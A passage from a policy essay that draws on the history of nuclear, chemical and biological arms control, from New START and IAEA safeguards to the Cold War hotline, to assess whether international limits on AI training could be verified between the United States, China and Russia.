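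In 2011 the United States and Russia each made all 18 inspections they were allowed that year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Russian news agency TASS counts 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications up to February 2023. Nine years at the full quota would make 324 inspections, so the two governments must have made almost every inspection allowed before they suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

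Inspections under New START never resumed. *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reported that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors could not get visas and other papers for the United States. Washington denied this. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, according to *The End of New START* from NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

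Russia also objected to American missile defences and had long argued that the United States could reverse its conversion of submarine launch tubes that no longer counted under the treaty. The second complaint had some substance. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening those tubes once the treaty ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

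Russia refused inspections but promised to stay within the numerical limits, and it seems mostly to have done so. The U.S. State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did nothing large-scale above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. In a letter to the secretary of state, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accuses Russia of having "repeatedly and blatantly violated" the treaty (Mast 2026). The accusation is accurate for inspections and data, which were also legal duties, but much less so for the weapons. Russia stopped disclosing data about three years before the limits expired. Withholding data is an easy way to punish a rival over another issue, since it takes effect at once and a government can reverse it. An AI agreement that depended on regular declarations would be vulnerable to the same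 tactic.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it "badly negotiated", DW (2026) reported, and asked for a better one. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. But when a reporter asked the American official in charge of arms control about a "gentlemen's agreement" on the limits, he said he knew of none, according to *State Department Official*, from the news site Antiwar.com.

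In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and no limits, and Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) complained that by December there were still no negotiations in any format.

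### The INF Treaty and the disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of weapons. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START*, American and Soviet teams began inspecting each other's bases on the same day in July 1988. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

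From then on, each side could monitor the other only by its own means. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

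Russian officials at first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States published its name in 2017, they acknowledged it and said that it flew less than 500 km. In January 2019 they invited foreign officers to see its launch canister and gave the range as 480 km. The United States did not attend, because looking at a canister does not show how far the missile can fly. Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, because US missile-defence launchers in Romania could in principle fire banned cruise missiles. The NATO allies backed the American finding, and Russia's change of story counts against Russia, but the decisive evidence is still secret.

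The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and test-launched a missile of the forbidden type 16 days later, the Federation of American Scientists noted. One reason it left was China, which had never joined. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The treaty barred the United States from having a weapon that its main rival in Asia was building in large numbers. An AI limit between two countries would come under similar strain if a third began to catch up with them.

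### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on intended use because the same anthrax culture can be used to test a vaccine or fill a bomb. The convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

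The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, and it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme at about the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Defectors later described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that, on one particular day, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

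Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them derelict. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969. A visit like this twenty years earlier might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme, although Soviet generals had other reasons to want it.

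In the 1990s the members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and defensive research. That September the *New York Times* revealed some of that research, including a CIA project to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered the project legal because its purpose was defensive, but an inspector might have found it hard to tell whether it was. No one has shown that the United States had an offensive programme at the time, yet it refused inspections for much the same reason as in Coe and Vaynman's model. The members have never agreed on a replacement.

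A ban on training AI models to attack power grids would also turn on purpose, and would be about as hard to check.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

All three states accepted international inspection of their chemical industries and former weapons plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check the declarations and watch the destruction of weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, the world's largest stock, and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States finished destroying its stock in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline. China declared former production sites but no stockpile.

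The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever done so. The United States weakened this power with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Since it made this exception for chemical plants, it would probably want one for the data centres its intelligence agencies use.

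In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. A similar agent nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies using chemical weapons in any of these cases, but OPCW laboratories confirmed the nerve agents in both poisonings, and the evidence of Russian responsibility is strong.

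The inspectors had verified the destruction of the weapons Russia declared, but a few grams of undeclared poison are enough for an assassination. The OPCW's work was still very valuable, since 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons could have killed vastly more people than the poison in a perfume bottle. An AI inspectorate might similarly verify every declared data centre and miss a small hidden one, which would be a serious problem if a dangerous model needed little compute.

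### Why China has refused nuclear limits

China has joined both conventions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it has. Its officials say that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger, must make deep cuts first. NTI cites a Pentagon estimate of just over 600 Chinese warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and a projection of 1,000 by 2030.

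A second reason is that secrecy protects a small arsenal. Suppose an attacker can find and destroy 90% of a country's weapons. A country with 600 would have 60 left to retaliate with, and a country with 4,000 would have 400. If disclosure raised the share destroyed to 98%, the smaller arsenal would have 12 left and the larger one 80. Chinese strategists have therefore long preferred to be vague about numbers and locations but open about intentions, above all by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. This argument is becoming somewhat weaker as China's arsenal grows. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite images, and China can't have expected to hide construction on that scale.

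American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, trade restrictions. Like Russia with New START, China withheld cooperation on arms control because of a separate dispute. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador again ruled out joining negotiations "at this stage", Liang reported.

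China's position may have softened slightly in November. In his statement for the Shenzhen summit, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he reported this accurately, China is willing to limit its arsenal, but only in return for a very large American cut.

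China is in a similar position in AI because it has far less compute than the United States. It could again say that the country with the most should cut first. China might accept an equal ceiling on the size of a training run more readily than a freeze on total compute, which would preserve the American lead. But inspectors checking compliance with the ceiling could still expose how much compute China has.

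### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The pledge still allowed ordinary espionage against governments and armies. It had no inspectors and no agreed penalty, but Obama could threaten to punish China. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions.

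The security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It had tracked 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It saw more than 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by May 2016. But the decline had begun around mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

Several other things could have caused the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and moving their hackers under a new command, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. The indictments and publicity may have persuaded Beijing that clumsy mass hacking was doing China more harm than good. FireEye could also count only what it detected, so a switch to fewer and stealthier operations would have looked the same as restraint. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at American technology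 and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, beginning the day after it.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less reason to protect the relationship. Hacking was already declining before the pledge, which probably helped to reduce it further for a year or two. A reciprocal pledge on AI could be useful even if it lasted no longer than that, provided nobody's plans depended on it being permanent.

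### Do states sign only what they would have done anyway?

A good compliance record may be weak evidence that an agreement changed what states did. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this about treaties in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties are shallow, and that states comply with them because doing so requires little change. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement, they argue, and the record of shallow treaties doesn't show that deep ones could work without it.

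Some arms agreements required steps that the United States had already decided to take. In November 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 whatever Russia did. Six months later he and Putin signed a treaty with the same numbers and no verification of its own, and both countries kept it. The United States had given up biological weapons before there was a convention against them. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

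One reply is that some treaties do change behaviour, and that researchers can test for this. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that International Monetary Fund members that had promised not to restrict payments for trade were less likely to impose restrictions later. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that these governments had been different before they signed, and that the effect shrank greatly once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with very similar non-signatories and still found an effect. No one can run such a test on the handful of treaties between nuclear powers, because it requires many countries to compare.

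The INF Treaty is a better answer, since both sides scrapped missiles they had recently deployed at great expense. But it came with the most intrusive inspections the two countries had accepted until then, which is what Downs and his colleagues would expect of a deep treaty. New START is harder to classify. Both countries planned their forces around its limits, so by the end they had to change little to comply. Yet the Federation of American Scientists calculates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both sides fully loaded their existing missiles and bombers, and neither did so while the limits lasted. If Russia and the United States start adding warheads after 2026, the treaty was probably restraining them. If they don't, it may have been shallow, or each may be holding off for fear of what the other would do.

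An agreement to report serious AI accidents would be shallow in this sense, and even if Beijing kept it consistently, Washington would learn little about whether Beijing would also keep to a limit on training.

### What a few cases can support about AI

Moscow accepted four of these agreements as legally binding and, if the accusations are right, broke the central promise of three. Even if the four were a random sample of all the treaties it might sign, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of breach would run from 19% to 99%, which is too wide to be of much use. The sample isn't random, because people remember treaties that ended in scandal, and treaties that governments refused to sign leave no compliance record. China has even fewer cases, and none involves a limit on a weapon it was building at the time.

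The cases are more useful as evidence of how agreements fail. In all three of its breaches, Moscow hid something small or ambiguous: laboratories that looked civilian, a missile's range, a few grams of poison. It did not try to hide hundreds of extra launchers. A ceiling on very large training runs should therefore be more likely to hold than a ban on a particular kind of research. It would still be somewhat harder to verify than a limit on launchers, because chips, unlike missile silos, can be smuggled.

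AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons do. The parties to New START had seven years to reach its limits, and the weapons it counted had changed little after fifteen years of the treaty. AI developers change their methods within months. A limit in FLOP that seemed strict at signing could be useless two years later if developers had learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute.

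Chinese and Russian negotiators will also look at how the United States behaved. It blocked inspections for germ weapons, left the INF Treaty and let New START lapse without answering Putin's offer, each time under a president who had not negotiated the agreement. It had legal grounds for each decision and, in the INF case, a serious complaint. But before opening its data centres, the Chinese government would have to consider whether the United States would keep its promises after the next election.

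## Nuclear safeguards as a model for AI, and where the comparison fails

China might find inspections easier to accept if the inspectors did not work for the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957, has provided inspectors for nuclear material for more than sixty years. It uses accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that states do not divert the material to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 of them at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the IAEA's 2022 budget for this work at about $150 million, which would buy only a few thousand AI chips.

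Most of the agency's authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament.

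### From the books to the Security Council

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. To do this, it requires each plant operator, often a private company, to keep accounts. The state also gives inspectors the plant's floor plan to compare with the building. Baker points out that even a false declaration helps, because its details give inspectors more chances to detect the lie.

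The agency then audits the books. It takes a plant's opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the closing stock. Any difference is "material unaccounted for". Measurement error alone can make this difference large. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could have 80 kg unaccounted for, which is enough for several bombs.

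Inspectors also measure the material themselves. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state wants 8 kg for a bomb. If it empties four cans, inspectors must check 44 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, but a quick weighing of each is enough. If it takes 200 g from each of 40 cans, inspectors need to check only five, but must measure each one precisely. Inspectors therefore make rough checks of many cans and precise checks of a few. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

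Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If nobody has broken the seal or entered the store, the last count still holds. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which they send to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of uranium. These samples can reveal that a plant has secretly made bomb-grade uranium, because such a plant is very hard to clean completely.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines success by two numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb, and the detection time is how soon inspectors should notice that this amount is missing.

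| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The detection time matches the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts if it had already built and tested everything else, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* explains. The quantities are more disputed. Critics cited by Baker think a bomb could need between an eighth and a half as much material, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* stresses that the agency never meant the figure as a minimum.

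When the figures don't add up, the agency asks the state to explain. It may count again or request a special inspection of places it does not normally visit. If that fails, the director general reports to the agency's 35-state board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency only has to show that inspectors cannot verify the state's compliance, not that the state is building a bomb. In practice, it seems to reserve referral for serious cases with clear evidence.

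### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT and passed its inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the declared ones they had been visiting. Inspections had failed to detect this work because the standard agreement under the NPT was designed to deal only with what a state declared. Baker reports several explanations for this gap. Negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought that few states could build them, and believed that no government would let inspectors roam. The agency also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria under agreements of this kind.

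The audits have a much better record. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under one of these agreements. Iraq is a partial exception. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War stopped it. The audits probably deterred cheating at declared sites, but states that wanted a bomb could still build secret facilities.

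After Iraq, the agency began using powers it already had, such as taking swipe samples. In 1997 its members agreed on the text of the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. States that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country.

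Inspectors still have to know where to look, and Baker concludes that they need tips from national intelligence agencies for this. An AI agency searching for hidden data centres in China would likewise depend heavily on American intelligence, which Beijing would have reason to distrust.

By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements and 144 of them had the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA. Even with the protocol, showing that a state has nothing hidden takes a long time. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states where both agreements were in force and it had applied safeguards. The EU also gave a total of 75 in 2026.

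### North Korea and Iran

The agency detected a false declaration by North Korea, but enforcement failed. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when it was last purified. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and so had more than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to comply.

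A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The IAEA's plan for 2025, *Safeguards in 2025*, still included being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested".

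The record in Iran is more mixed. Safeguards failed to detect Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz before it became public in 2002. Later, under the Additional Protocol, inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. By then the United States had left the 2015 deal that limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 and then enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sent to the agency's board in May, assessed the open questions in full. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, with Russia and China voting against.

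That same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It last estimated that Iran had about 441 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

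The IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, and by November the IAEA had visited many of the undamaged sites. But another war broke out on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November 2026, the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

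The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that nothing technical prevents access. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador argued that the critics were blaming the victim, according to Iranian state television's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to account for its uranium, but it probably also fears that whatever it shows inspectors will become a target. The attacks destroyed much of its enrichment capacity, but they also ended the regular measurements from which everyone knew how much enriched uranium it had. A government that expected its rivals to bomb data centres would hesitate to declare one.

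### The five exempt powers

The NPT does not require the United States, China or Russia to accept safeguards. Each has made a "voluntary offer" that lets the IAEA apply safeguards to material at selected civilian facilities. They can also withdraw material, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* mentions material "withdrawn from safeguards" in its account of the five nuclear-weapon states. Their bombs and the plants that made them are outside the system.

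The five made these offers partly to reassure other states. During the NPT negotiations, states such as Japan feared that inspections would raise their nuclear industries' costs and expose their secrets, while American firms would not be inspected. Baker reports that the offers to open commercial plants were critical in easing these fears.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts it as a success that 92% of UN members belong to the IAEA. That is very little evidence that the three powers would accept inspection themselves, because safeguards mainly bind other states. The United States and China could plausibly support an AI agency that inspected every country except them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the nuclear arrangement "structural domination" of the states without weapons. India refused to join the NPT because it considered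 the treaty discriminatory, and it later built a bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments discussed a system that would have bound the great powers too. A committee advising the American government had concluded that inspection alone could not work, since a state would always be tempted to hide something in its own plants. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them.

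The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then negotiate controls, and the veto would remain.

Either order left one side exposed. If disarmament came first, the United States would lose its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Neither government did much to reassure the other. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, in the middle of the talks, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December the UN's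 atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Historians still disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms, in which case better sequencing would not have helped. The same dispute over sequencing could arise with AI. If the United States offered to stop training larger models only after inspectors had accounted for every Chinese chip, China would reveal its weakness while the American lead continued. A treaty could divide both steps into small stages, but a country that stopped work would still have its AI lead, just as it would still know how to build a bomb.

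### Matching the parts to AI

Proposals for an AI agency usually treat chips as the counterpart of plutonium and enriched uranium. Some parallels between nuclear safeguards and AI rules are much closer than others.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | Chips have ordinary civilian uses in every industry |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | A data centre can train a forbidden model without any change to its equipment |
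| Diversion of material | Undeclared training | All the chips may stay where the state declared them |
| A finished bomb | Model weights | Anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost |
| Significant quantity | Ceiling on training compute | Better methods lower the amount a developer needs |

Like uranium, AI chips are physical objects that inspectors could record as they leave the factory, and Baker notes that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. But chips don't emit radiation, and computing leaves nothing like the uranium particles that exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. An agency would also find it harder to focus on a few sites, because banks, hospitals and armies all use AI chips, whereas almost nobody needs separated plutonium.

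The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for diversion. A state that diverts plutonium has to take it from somewhere, so a careful audit can show the loss. But an AI company could train a forbidden model on declared chips in a declared building, and inspectors who counted the chips would find none missing. They would have to know what the chips were doing, perhaps from hardware that logs their activity.

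Inspectors would also have to detect violations in time. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make the bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection times on how long that takes. With AI, training the model is itself the forbidden act. If a training run takes three months, a yearly inspection could come nine months after the model was finished.

Suppose a treaty banned undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 32,000 of them, the AI equivalent of a significant quantity, could complete such a run in 90 days. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about forty significant quantities. Eight kilograms of plutonium will also be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while the number of chips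 needed to build a dangerous model would fall as training became more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to build an equally capable model, about 3,600 chips would be enough after two years, and the agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting smaller sites.

Unlike a finished bomb, model weights are easy to copy. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so no audit can reveal the theft. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the agency could check that the uranium from its bombs was accounted for, but nobody could check that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Safeguards might therefore help prevent the training of a dangerous model, but they could do little once the weights had spread.

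Many nuclear plants belong to companies, and governments require them to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors, so private ownership is less of an obstacle to AI inspections than it first appears. However, an AI developer's most valuable secrets are stored on the machines that inspectors would examine, sometimes along with the data of thousands of customers who rent those machines.

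Even with perfect accounts, an agency would find it easier to measure the size of a training run than to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur.

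### The dispute over an AI agency

Baker, who did this work mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic that states could verify limits on very large training runs. He argues that with enough preparation, each major obstacle would be no worse than one that some nuclear agreement has overcome. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missile bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. His optimism depends on someone developing ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on states setting up a limited system early that they can strengthen later.

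The weak point in this argument is that Baker takes his precedents from different agreements. States without nuclear weapons accepted an inventory of all their nuclear material. The superpowers declared all the missiles and bombers that their treaties limited and let inspectors check them, but civilian companies do not use those weapons. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need an inventory of chips across each country's economy. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a full inventory of a great power's nuclear material, which no agreement has achieved.

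Other supporters treat the agency as proof that strict international control is possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes nuclear safeguards and the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, including nuclear weapons. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods to verify AI risks and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

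Critics object that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the argument that the bombing of Hiroshima united governments and that nothing has done the same for AI. This overstates how united governments were, since the Baruch Plan stalled less than eighteen months after Hiroshima. But everyone negotiating the plan knew what the bomb could do. Critics also object that software is intangible. Supporters can reply that chips are physical, although this helps only while dangerous models need a lot of them.

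Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically "practically impossible". He cited the likely secrecy of the most advanced work, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. The last two would matter less for a limit on the few data centres that can train a frontier model, but secrecy would still be a difficulty.

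Supporters would also need to offer governments something in return for accepting inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the NPT makes access to peaceful nuclear technology conditional on safeguards. An AI agency could offer chips or the use of advanced models in the same way. But a government that can download a leading Chinese model for free has less reason to accept inspectors to get access to an American one. China has even less reason, because it makes its own models and some of its own chips.

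Some sceptics of the nuclear model prefer an organisation like those for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would check whether each country regulated its civilian developers properly. Other countries could restrict trade with those that failed. This would expose fewer secrets, since national regulators would inspect the developers. But the proposal leaves out military AI, and Washington and Beijing may not trust each other's regulators to report violations by their own national champions.

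*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) favours an outright ban on superintelligence. A ban would avoid arguments over how much each side may build, but someone would still have to check that nobody was building it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency alongside a partnership of American allies that develops frontier AI together. China would probably see this as a version of the Baruch Plan in which the United States keeps its nuclear weapons.

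The same proposal, like Baker, would let the agency start small and grow, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants, and governments then would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the IAEA's founding, and governments were persuaded to strengthen the system by the discovery that Iraq had nearly built a bomb under it.

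## When rivals have shared warnings and safety technology

Rivals have also helped each other avoid accidents without limiting weapons or admitting inspectors. Governments can accept this kind of cooperation more easily than limits or inspections because they decide each time what to reveal and can stop whenever they like. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency line between their leaders and warned each other about missile tests. American officials also told the Soviets about a lock that prevents people from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. The United States and China have been signing agreements on crisis communication since 1998 but have benefited much less from them.

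### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

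The Washington-Moscow hotline has always carried written messages rather than phone calls, which gave leaders time to translate, think and consult before they answered. It began as a teleprinter link, switched to fax in the 1980s and has used email since 2008. Operators at both ends tested it every hour. The United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

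The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American carrier aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and without the message their officers might have thought that the United States was entering the war. The hotline was much less useful after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, because the invasion was deliberate and there was no misunderstanding to clear up. Jimmy Carter used the line to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter told a television interviewer that this was false.

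Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and that Ronald Reagan's defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises". Nobody can know how those crises would have gone without it.

### Rules for ships and notice of missile tests

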